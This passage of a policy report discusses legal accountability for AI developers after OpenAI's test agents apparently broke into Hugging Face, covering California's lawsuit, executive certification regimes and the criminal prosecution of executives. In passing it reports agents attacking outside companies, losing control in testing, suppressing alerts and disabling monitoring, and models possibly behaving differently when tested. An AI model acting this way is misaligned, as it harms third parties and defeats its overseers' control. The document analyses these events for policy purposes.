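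The state has good reasons not to lead with SB 53, although its maximum penalty is 400 times that of the Unfair Competition Law. The Hugging Face incident may not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and the law's ban on false statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exemption for misleading the public. OpenAI also seems to think SB 53 is too weak. In August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

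### What OpenAI told the investigators

In September 2025 Bonta was on good terms with Altman. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that they had discussed a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide, and that Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's response. A year later he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September 2026 he served a subpoena.

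He sued less than seven weeks later, accusing OpenAI of stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the company had supplied "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about other incidents.

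Seven weeks is a short time to collect and review a large set of records, so a judge may consider the delay ordinary, though Bonta sees it as obstruction. But OpenAI had already investigated the attack and published a long technical report on it, so it must have had the underlying logs and messages readily available. In a reply quoted by CBS News, OpenAI said it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so.

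OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has since called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office's statement, quoted by The Vanguard USA (2026), refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents". Those phrases suggest more than OpenAI admitted, because losing control of an agent might mean that it attacked a stranger's database, or only that it reached a website it was supposed to avoid. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the cases were serious until OpenAI describes each one.

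OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out. This is a fair complaint about priorities, since Anthropic's and Google's models also broke into companies, but it is a weak legal defence. Bonta may also act against other developers. In September he said his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

OpenAI points out that it published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps are to its credit, but the independent report is weaker evidence than it sounds because the company limited what METR could examine.

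### Why Altman is not a defendant

Bonta named OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants, along with 100 "Does", placeholders for people or companies the state may identify later. He told reporters that new technology does not put "the people behind it" above the law, but he does not seem to have explained why he did not name Altman.

Other plaintiffs have sued Altman personally.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Subject | Altman a defendant? |
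|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe | April, in San Francisco | Private claim against OpenAI | Yes |
| State of Florida | 1 June | ChatGPT's safety | Yes |
| Michael Lines | June | Injury he blames on ChatGPT's design | Yes |
| State of California | 16 November, in San Francisco | Testing of AI agents | No |

Bonta's office has also pursued executives. In May 2026 it settled with MV Realty, a company that had put liens on homeowners' properties. The settlement barred the company, its chief executive and its chief operating officer for five years from any business in California that needs a real estate licence, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Consumer Protection* (2026).

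Bonta most likely left Altman out of the suit for lack of evidence. An executive is not liable under the Unfair Competition Law just for holding the job. The state has to show that he took part in the practice or controlled it, and nothing published so far shows what Altman knew before the attack. Suing the companies first lets Bonta collect the documents that would show this, and including unnamed defendants makes it easier to add people later. He also doesn't need Altman in the case, because the companies would have to carry out the orders he wants.

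Leaving Altman out of the lawsuit means any penalty would fall on OpenAI, so he has less reason to change how he makes decisions. But a weak personal claim that a judge quickly dismissed would probably have helped him.

### The chatbot lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Florida's case contains the most specific public allegation about a chief executive's own safety decision. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI companies and Altman on ten claims, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). In the complaint, his office seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless" conduct.

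Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the May 2024 release of its GPT-4o model to get ahead of Google, and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. When safety staff asked for more time, "Altman personally overruled them", according to the complaint as quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If true, this would be the clearest known case of a frontier developer's chief executive overriding safety staff. Discovery can settle this kind of claim, because there should be messages asking for more time, and the people who sent them can testify.

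Until its claims are tested in court, a complaint is one side's account and can be wrong. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) states as fact that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over safety concerns in 2023, but the law firm that reviewed the dismissal found otherwise.

By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, the Associated Press reported. The states say ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied in October that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who carried out a mass school shooting in the province, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

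Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, wrongly describes the experimental model as one OpenAI had released in July.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The commission can demand documents and sworn testimony without suing. It can also close an inquiry without publishing what it learned.

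In May 2026 Bonta's office said California's investigations and lawsuits against Meta and TikTok had helped expose the scale and "intentionality" of the harm to young users. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. But a settlement can spare an executive from testifying, as it did for Mark Zuckerberg in the shareholders' suit over Cambridge Analytica.

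### Altman and Musk on the witness stand

Altman's longest known questioning under oath came in a private lawsuit. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning its nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland in the last week of April 2026, and Musk testified first, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026).

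On 18 May the jury found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether they were true. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer planned an appeal and that an antitrust question was still open.

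Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, made Altman's honesty the centre of the case. He confronted Altman with comments from eight witnesses, including Musk, that Altman had misled or lied to others, according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. When Molo asked whether he was honest, Altman replied, "I believe so." Molo challenged the wording, and Altman changed his answer to yes (Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*). The tobacco executives also answered with beliefs in 1994, but none of them faced a follow-up like that from a lawyer who had hours to question them.

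Some of the evidence favoured Altman. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, and Bret Taylor, the chair, said he had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. Documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. Altman said he generally stayed out of decisions where he might have a conflict.

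Altman's honesty matters to a board that relies on him for information about safety, but the trial revealed little about particular safety decisions. The best evidence was Zico Kolter's testimony about the delays his safety committee had requested. Musk was suing over a charity, so his lawyers had little reason to ask how OpenAI decides whether to stop a dangerous test. The verdict came about a week before OpenAI's staff first noticed the agents' message board, so Altman could not have testified about it.

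Musk, who runs a rival developer, complained while testifying that the questions were "designed to trick me". The judge had ordered him to remain available, but he was absent for the closing arguments, and OpenAI's lawyer pointed this out to the jury.

### What legal pressure added to the companies' own reports

| Subject | What OpenAI had volunteered | What legal proceedings added |
|---|---|---|
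| Loss of control during tests | A detailed account of the Hugging Face attack and, in September, six more incidents | A total of more than 80, given to Bonta's office |
| The safety committee | That it could delay a release | Kolter's testimony that it had formally asked for two delays |
| Why colleagues distrusted Altman | A summary citing a "breakdown in trust", without examples | Former colleagues' testimony and a critical 2022 memo by Mira Murati, then chief technology officer |
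| Who let the June test continue | That on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it | Nothing yet |

The trial also exposed records that nobody would have volunteered, including Brockman's private work journals and text messages between Musk and Zuckerberg about OpenAI. Investigators of a safety decision would want this kind of material, because anyone who wrote at the time about letting the agents continue probably wrote more frankly than the company would in a report.

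Voluntary reports were still the better source on how the Hugging Face attack happened. Much of what Bonta alleges about it in the opening pages of his complaint was already in OpenAI's account. He also uses OpenAI's later disclosure, in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

This gives developers' lawyers a reason to advise publishing less. California's best protection against that is to treat developers that disclose problems more leniently than those that hide them. A judge setting penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can consider how serious and how wilful the misconduct was, so Bonta could ask for small penalties over incidents that OpenAI reported promptly and large ones over any it hid.

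## Certification and named responsible executives

California probably left Altman out of its lawsuit because nothing published shows what he knew before the Hugging Face attack. A law can reduce this problem by naming in advance the executive responsible for a particular risk. After an accident, investigators would then know who was responsible and could ask what that person did about the risk.

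Attempts to assign blame after a failure often don't succeed in large companies, because many people each contribute a small part of a decision. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission reported that senior bankers had avoided blame for failures around the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", as quoted in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

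Regulators can make an executive personally responsible for a risk in two ways. Certification requires the executive to confirm at a particular time that, for example, a privacy programme is working. A rule that names a responsible executive gives that person a continuing duty, whether or not they sign anything.

### Zuckerberg's privacy certifications

In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The new order took effect in April 2020 and lasts at least 20 years. It requires Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies "in all material respects", and that the company knows of no material breach it has not corrected or reported. They also sign a yearly certificate covering the whole order. Facebook's *FTC Agreement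 Brings Rigorous New Standards for Protecting Your Privacy* (2019) described the process as one that "stops at the desk of our CEO".

When Zuckerberg signs a certification, he may rely entirely on what he personally knows, certificates from knowledgeable staff, summaries of the company's privacy reviews and serious issues in its incident reports. The commissioners who approved the settlement wrote that false certifications would expose him to civil and criminal penalties (FTC (2019)). But if his staff had misled him, he could argue that he relied on sources the order allowed.

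The FTC's order protects people who might contradict Zuckerberg. An outside assessor, whom the FTC must approve, reviews the programme every two years and may not rely mainly on management's word. Only an independent privacy committee of the board can remove the compliance officers. Removing a director for doing that committee's work in good faith takes two-thirds of the shareholder votes. Zuckerberg has about 60%, so he cannot do it alone.

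No case accusing Zuckerberg of signing a false certificate is publicly known, but the FTC has accused Meta of breaking the order. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (January 2025) recounts that the first outside assessment found weaknesses that together presented substantial risks to the public. In May 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until an assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta sued, and an appeals court revived its challenge in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). The government was still defending the proceeding in April 2026 (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

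That first assessment covered October 2020 to April 2021, but Zuckerberg's duty to certify quarterly began only with the first full quarter after the order's first anniversary. The assessor's findings therefore do not show that he signed anything false. No public evidence shows that his signature has improved the programme.

### The order that follows Drizly's chief executive

A 2020 breach at Drizly, an online alcohol delivery service, affected 2.5 million customers. The FTC alleged that the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known of security problems two years before it, and took action against both. The Record's *FTC seeks action against Drizly — and its CEO — for cybersecurity failures* called the action against Rellas an unusual step. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

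The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2023 required Rellas to certify Drizly's compliance every year while he ran the company. For ten years, if he becomes majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security at another company that holds data on at least 25,000 consumers, he must make sure it has a full security programme within 180 days. He must also report any change of role within 14 days, under penalty of perjury. The order does not fine him, but breaking it could bring civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

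The FTC explained that executives often move between companies despite blemishes on their records (FTC). Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner, objected to naming Rellas because she thought the agency was substituting its judgement for the company's about what a chief executive should attend to. The FTC's approach proved useful in Drizly's case because Uber, which had bought the company, closed it in 2024, which would have left little for an order against Drizly alone to govern.

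A similar order would suit AI, where people often leave one developer to start another. Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati all held senior jobs at OpenAI before founding their own companies. Unlike an order against a developer, a personal order would still bind a chief executive who left.

### Aviation's accountable executive

US aviation rules define the responsible executive by the powers that person holds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airlines to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards and checking that precautions work. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2025) requires each company to identify an "accountable executive" who has the final say over its operations, controls the money and staff those operations need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. A safety manager with no budget does not meet this definition.

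The executive develops and signs a safety policy that commits the company to providing the necessary resources and treating safety as its highest priority. They must also review safety performance regularly, order corrections, and appoint enough managers to look for hazards and monitor precautions. Those managers act on the executive's behalf and report back regularly.

The FAA rule sets no penalty for an accountable executive who does the job badly. The agency normally acts against the company, by fining it or suspending the certificate it needs to operate. There seems to be no public record of an accountable executive being penalized under the rule, so it is useful mainly because it makes clear who can spend money on a problem.

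In 2024 the FAA extended its rule requiring safety management systems from large airlines to charter companies, some air tour operators and aircraft manufacturers. Manufacturers such as Boeing have until May 2027 to put a system in place. They must then send the FAA a summary of confidential safety reports from employees every six months. By contrast, California's SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to send employees' reports to anyone beyond their own officers and directors.

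### Senior managers in British banking

The UK's Senior Managers Regime covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

Each senior manager, including the chief executive, has a statement of responsibilities listing what they answer for. The regulators require firms to make someone responsible for certain subjects, including the firm's culture and its handling of whistleblowers. The firm also maps everyone's responsibilities so that regulators can see whether anything is missing. Senior managers need the regulators' approval before they start. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally refused an application.

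Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control the area they run. This standard is stricter than the Facebook order because a manager can be at fault for failing to discover a problem. Regulators can fine managers or ban them from the industry. Banks must also defer part of senior staff's bonuses so they can withhold it if something goes wrong.

#### Enforcement

Regulators have rarely used these powers. The consultancy Bovill found that they completed one enforcement action in the regime's first seven years (GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*). In that case, they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 after he tried to identify a whistleblower. The one completed action was 1.5% of the investigations opened, and more than half were unfinished (Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*). The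 FCA has argued that such figures need context because the regime covered only 811 firms at first and about 48,000 joined in December 2019.

In April 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many lost access to their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the supplier was ready to run the system. The case is the most useful precedent for an AI company because the regulator penalised an executive for accepting assurances he should have tested.

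The third successful action was a fine of £118,808 on the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, according to JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined*.

#### Evidence that it changed behaviour

The PRA's 2020 evaluation used regulatory data, interviews, and surveys of its own supervisors and of 140 firms and their senior managers. Of those who responded, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

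The PRA itself urged caution about its survey of the firms it regulates. Reid pointed out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 regulated firms. The bigger problem seems to me to be that senior managers have little reason to tell a regulator that its rules have changed nothing.

The evaluation also found that firms reported disciplining senior managers for breaking the conduct rules only 16 times in about four and a half years, across about 7,850 senior management roles. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

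The best evidence of a change in culture comes from surveys of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of that rise the regime caused.

In July 2025 the government consulted on reducing the rules' burden on firms while maintaining high standards, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025).

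### The Online Safety Act's named managers

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online platforms to protect users, particularly children, from illegal and harmful material. The media regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from a company and make it name a senior manager who can ensure that it answers. If the company then commits an offence, for example by ignoring the demand or knowingly giving false information, the named manager also commits one unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

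A separate offence covers companies that ignore certain Ofcom orders to protect children. Their officers can also be guilty if they consented to the failure or caused it by neglect.

The offence for named managers covers only obstructing the regulator, not running a dangerous service. But it would have suited the requests that AI companies left unanswered in 2026. If House Democrats or Bonta's office could have made OpenAI name a manager responsible for a complete reply, that manager would have had a strong reason to provide one.

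Prosecuting a manager who lives abroad would be difficult. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for not answering a request for information, and the company had already gone to court in the United States to resist it.

| Model | What the executive puts their name to | What counts as a breach | Personal penalty | Known use against individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
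| Facebook order | Quarterly and yearly certificates | A false certificate | Civil and criminal | None against Zuckerberg |
| Drizly order | Yearly certificate at Drizly; sworn reports on later jobs | No security programme at a later company; a false report | Civil penalties; prosecution for perjury | The order itself; no known breach |
| Aviation | Safety policy | Failing to see that the safety system works | None in the rule | Apparently none |
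| UK banking | Statement of responsibilities | Failing to take reasonable steps | Fine or ban | Three actions, by JD Supra's count |
| Online Safety Act | Nothing; the company names them | Failing to take all reasonable steps to make the company answer | Up to two years in prison | Ofcom's early fines were on companies |

### What an AI certificate could say

An AI law could combine these approaches. The chief executive would sign a certificate before each major training run, any test of a frontier model that can use tools, and each release. The table gives an example.

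| The chief executive certifies that | On whose evidence | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covers every run in which the model can use tools, except those listed | Head of security | Yes, by comparing the list of runs with the monitoring records |
| Staff have resolved every serious alarm, except those listed | Incident responders | Yes, from the alarm logs |
| Testers tried to break out of the test environment within the past month and failed | Testers who did not build it | Partly: an outsider can repeat the attempt, but a model may find another way out |
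| The company ran every test that its safety framework requires | Evaluation staff and embedded evaluators | Yes |
| The chief executive read the safety staff's advice and any written dissent | The signed documents | Yes, though only that they received them |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The chief executive's own judgement | No |

The first five statements are about what the company did, and someone with its records could disprove most of them if they were false. The public cares most about the last statement, which nobody could prove false before an accident.

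A certificate's timing matters as well as its wording. On Facebook's schedule, a certificate for April to June 2026 would have been due by 14 August, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A certificate tied to OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber evaluations would have been due on 7 July, the day they resumed. To sign it, Altman would have needed a statement about open alarms from the responders, who had found the administrator-level break-in two days earlier. They would have had to either report the break-in or sign a statement that omitted it.

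The certificate might still have failed, because Altman could have read about the break-in and missed its significance, as the leaders of incident response apparently did. But Bonta would now have a dated document showing what Altman had been told.

The law should use aviation's test to decide who signs, because companies would otherwise prefer to name a safety officer. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the signer would clearly be the chief executive. Google's case is less clear, because Demis Hassabis runs the laboratory but Sundar Pichai controls the company that pays for it. Requiring both to sign would be simplest.

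Penalties could be modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley, which reserves prison for executives who knowingly certify a false report. An AI law could add a fine for careless statements, using the British test of whether the executive took reasonable steps. An executive who checked carefully and turned out to be wrong should face no penalty, or sensible people would refuse the job.

### Proposals and existing routes

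In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to file a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The final version dropped an earlier draft's threat of prosecution for perjury. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and the state laws passed since then do not require an executive's signature.

None of the leading federal ideas that AP listed in December 2026 would require executives to certify anything personally. The executives who signed the White House accord in September promised that their companies would adopt certain controls, but did not certify that the controls were in place or agree to any penalty.

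From December 2027, the EU will require a signed declaration for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The declaration must give the signer's name and position, but the signer need not be the chief executive. General-purpose models do not need a declaration.

New York may offer the easiest way to make an AI developer's chief executive sign a certification. The office that will oversee frontier developers sits inside the Department of Financial Services, which already requires the top executive and head of cybersecurity at each company it regulates to sign a yearly statement either certifying that the company materially complied with the state's cybersecurity rules or admitting that it did not. In 2022 the department fined the cruise company Carnival, which held insurance licences, $5 million after finding, among other things, that three years of its certificates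 were improper. The AI office can write regulations, but nobody has tested whether it could require a similar signature from Altman or Amodei.

### Box-ticking, delegation and what nobody can measure

Certification can become a paperwork exercise. *SMCR*, a review of the banking regime's first three years by the industry's trade body, UK Finance, found that senior managers understood how regulators could hold them to account. But some respondents complained that the rules had led firms to focus on recording decisions at the expense of culture. The low number of disciplinary reports to the PRA gives this complaint some support.

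For AI companies, however, a certificate would be worth having even if it only made them record their safety decisions and who made them. The public still does not know, for example, who let OpenAI's June test continue. But a certificate would be a poor substitute for someone checking those decisions.

A chief executive can also protect themselves by collecting signed certificates from subordinates. The Facebook order makes this easy because it entitles Zuckerberg to rely on his staff's certificates. The Drizly order is a little stricter, since Rellas could rely only on experts whom it was reasonable to trust. Abarca's case shows that a regulator can go further and ask whether the executive tested the assurances he received. An AI law should adopt that standard, so that a chief executive who knows that monitoring has gaps cannot rely on a subordinate's certificate that it works.

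Junior staff who respond to alarms would need protection too. Signing a statement about unresolved alarms exposes them to some legal risk, and they may feel pressure to leave out an alarm that could delay a release. The law should protect anyone who refuses to sign or who attaches an objection, and should require the company to send those objections to the board's safety committee.

The hardest problem with certification is that nobody can yet measure whether a frontier model is safe, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A bank's finance chief can at least compare the accounts with the bank's cash and loans. An honest chief executive of an AI developer could not certify that a model is safe, and a less careful one might do so and give the public false confidence.

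Chief executives should therefore certify what they believe and why. They could estimate the chance that the model causes a catastrophe, say what evidence would change that estimate, and attach the estimates of safety staff who disagree. The numbers might be little better than guesses, and nobody could prosecute an executive for an honest estimate that turned out wrong. But if a chief executive certified that the risk was negligible while telling colleagues it was 10%, investigators could compare the two statements.

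## Criminal prosecution of executives for safety failures

A chief executive can go to prison for knowingly signing a false certificate. Convicting one for creating a danger is much harder, because American prosecutors usually have to prove what the executive knew or intended. Under a few laws, mostly on food, drugs and pollution, they can instead rely on the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which requires only that the executive had the power to prevent the violation.

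Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that a crime normally needs both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. People act knowingly when they are practically certain of the result, recklessly when they see a serious risk and ignore it, and negligently when they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. Safety failures usually come from recklessness or negligence, but many serious crimes require knowledge or intent.

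### Dotterweich and Park

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The government prosecuted him and the company for shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury convicted him but not the company. According to UNODC, the United Nations crime office, his sentence was a $500 fine on each count, with payment suspended on two of them, and 60 days' probation. An appeals court reversed the conviction because it thought only the company could break this law, unless Dotterweich was hiding behind a sham company.

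In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to restore the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, a drug company's president. Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company acts only through people, and that customers cannot test a drug for themselves. Congress could therefore put the risk on anyone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", who at least has a chance to discover it. Frankfurter accepted that the jury had convicted Dotterweich but acquitted the company, writing that jurors may have thought the responsible person should be punished because fining the company would merely raise its costs. The dissenters objected that there was no evidence that Dotterweich knew of the shipments.

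John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found the same problem in a Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in March 1972, although conditions had improved by then. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He testified that he had asked his head of legal affairs about Baltimore and learned that the vice-president there was dealing with it. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250.

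In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. It held that officers must look for and correct violations, and take steps to prevent them. If an officer offers evidence that he was "powerless" to prevent a violation, prosecutors must disprove this beyond reasonable doubt. Park could not use reliance on his subordinates as a defense, because the Philadelphia letter had already warned him that his system was failing. Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought the jury should have been required to find at least that Park was careless.

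A first offence under the food and drug law is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison, unless the defendant meant to defraud or mislead. Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, calls the Park case "seldom used" (*Under U.S. v. Park*).

A more recent case is closer to AI testing. Four executives of Synthes, a medical device company, pleaded guilty in 2009 as responsible officers after the company tested a bone cement on patients without the FDA permission it needed. Three patients died. The judge sent the executives to prison for five to nine months. OpenAI, by contrast, needed no one's permission to test how well its agents could hack. The doctrine determines who is liable for a violation, so it cannot be used when the dangerous act breaks no law.

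### Four prosecutions compared

| Executive | The failure | What he knew | Conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart Parnell, Peanut Corporation of America | Salmonella in peanut products, 2008–09: nine deaths, 714 known illnesses | That the company shipped contaminated or untested products with false certificates | Fraud, conspiracy, obstruction and food offences with intent to defraud (2014) | 28 years in prison |
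| Jack and Peter DeCoster, Quality Egg | Salmonella in eggs, 2010: about 1,900 known illnesses | No evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated, prosecutors conceded | Food offence as responsible officers (guilty pleas, 2014) | Three months in prison and a $100,000 fine each |
| Don Blankenship, Massey Energy | Explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, 2010: 29 deaths | That the mine kept breaking safety rules, from daily reports | Conspiracy to wilfully break mine-safety rules (2015); acquitted of misleading investors | One year in prison and a $250,000 fine |
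| Joe Sullivan, Uber | Theft of data on 57 million people, 2016 | That the theft had happened while the FTC was investigating Uber's security | Obstruction and concealing a felony (2022) | Three years' probation and a $50,000 fine |

The difference in punishment had very little to do with the number of deaths. Blankenship got one year in prison for conspiring to break safety rules at a mine where 29 people died. That was the maximum, because Congress had made wilfully breaking a mine-safety rule a misdemeanour. Parnell's sentence was 28 times as long, mainly because he had defrauded his customers.

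Both men also left prosecutors unusually good evidence, which few chief executives will do. When an employee told Parnell that test results had not arrived, he replied, "Just ship it." Blankenship recorded his own telephone calls, and prosecutors played some of them to the jury.

The DeCosters' case is the best modern test of the responsible officer doctrine. They argued that the Constitution did not allow prison for an offence that required no guilty knowledge, but an appeals court rejected that argument by two votes to one in 2016. One of the two judges in the majority wrote that the doctrine requires at least negligence and that the DeCosters had been negligent, so the case does not settle whether a careful executive could go to prison.

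Sullivan, Uber's head of security, paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. He did not cause the breach, and he probably would not have been charged if Uber had reported it promptly. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, who also knew about the hack. The head of security at an AI developer could reasonably worry about ending up in Sullivan's position.

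### Why senior executives usually escape

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, prosecutors charged two BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges. A jury acquitted a BP vice-president of lying to investigators about how much oil was leaking. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter, but prosecutors never charged its chief executive, Tony Hayward. His apparent inattention to the well was poor management, but it also would have made him very hard to convict.

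General Motors paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case over its ignition switch. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and the US attorney, Preet Bharara, explained that selling a car with a deadly defect was not in itself a federal crime. At Boeing, prosecutors charged only a former test pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The California power company PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment started, but prosecutors charged no executives.

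These outcomes had different causes, but senior executives were usually several steps away from the fatal decision. Prosecutors could also get a large settlement from the company without having to prove to a jury what any one person knew.

### Evidence on deterrence

Hawley predicts that AI companies would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train agents if they were liable for what the agents did, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. This is plausible, but no study seems to isolate how convicting an executive affects safety at other companies. Such convictions are so rare that a reliable study may be impossible.

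Coal mining shows how hard it is to tell whether prosecuting executives improves safety. Deaths in American coal mines fell from 48 in 2010 to 12 in 2015, but a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of Massey Energy, only in December 2015. Deaths then fell to eight in 2016 and rose to 15 in 2017. Stricter inspections and a shrinking industry probably explain much more of the decline than his trial did.

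Research on other kinds of enforcement is better. The economists David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. Johnson later studied the press releases that regulators issued about workplace-safety fines above a certain amount. Comparing cases just above and below that amount, he found that one press release led to 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. He estimated that it would take about 210 extra inspections to get the same result.

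A 2014 review led by the criminologist Sally Simpson pooled studies of corporate crime and found little evidence that legal punishment alone reduces it. Combining measures, such as inspections and penalties, worked better. Rare prosecutions would be a poor substitute for regular inspections of AI developers. Johnson's result suggests that a well-publicised trial could influence other companies too, but a fine that made the news might do so at far lower cost.

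### What prosecutors could charge after an AI incident

Federal and state laws already cover some of what an executive might do before or after an AI accident. The table shows how these laws apply to the Hugging Face incident.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to a federal agency | A deliberate, material lie | No public sign of one |
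| Obstruction | For example, destroying or falsifying records to impede a federal investigation, even before it begins | No public sign of it |
| Computer crime | Intentional access without authorisation | A poor fit, because no one told the agents to attack |
| Concealing a felony | Someone committed a federal felony, and the defendant knew and took steps to hide it | Doubtful, because there may have been no felony |
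| Involuntary manslaughter under state law | A death caused by criminal negligence or, in some states, recklessness | Nobody died |
| Violation as a responsible corporate officer | A breach of a law that the doctrine covers | No such law covers AI testing |

Dishonesty after an accident is an AI executive's clearest risk of prosecution. In August 2026, 15 Republican state attorneys general sent Sam Altman a letter warning him to preserve records of the attack (Mack 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). The letter would make it hard for OpenAI to pass off missing messages as routine deletion. California's accusation of stonewalling, which Johnson reported in November, is much less serious because replying slowly is a crime only if someone is trying to impede the inquiry.

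The FTC's inquiry adds to the risk. If the FTC asked a developer about break-ins and an executive hid a new one, that executive would be in much the same position as Sullivan. An executive who hid a break-in before any inquiry began might face less legal risk than Sullivan did. He concealed a felony that human hackers had committed, but if an AI agent breaks into a company and no person intended it, there may be no felony to conceal.

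#### The intent requirement

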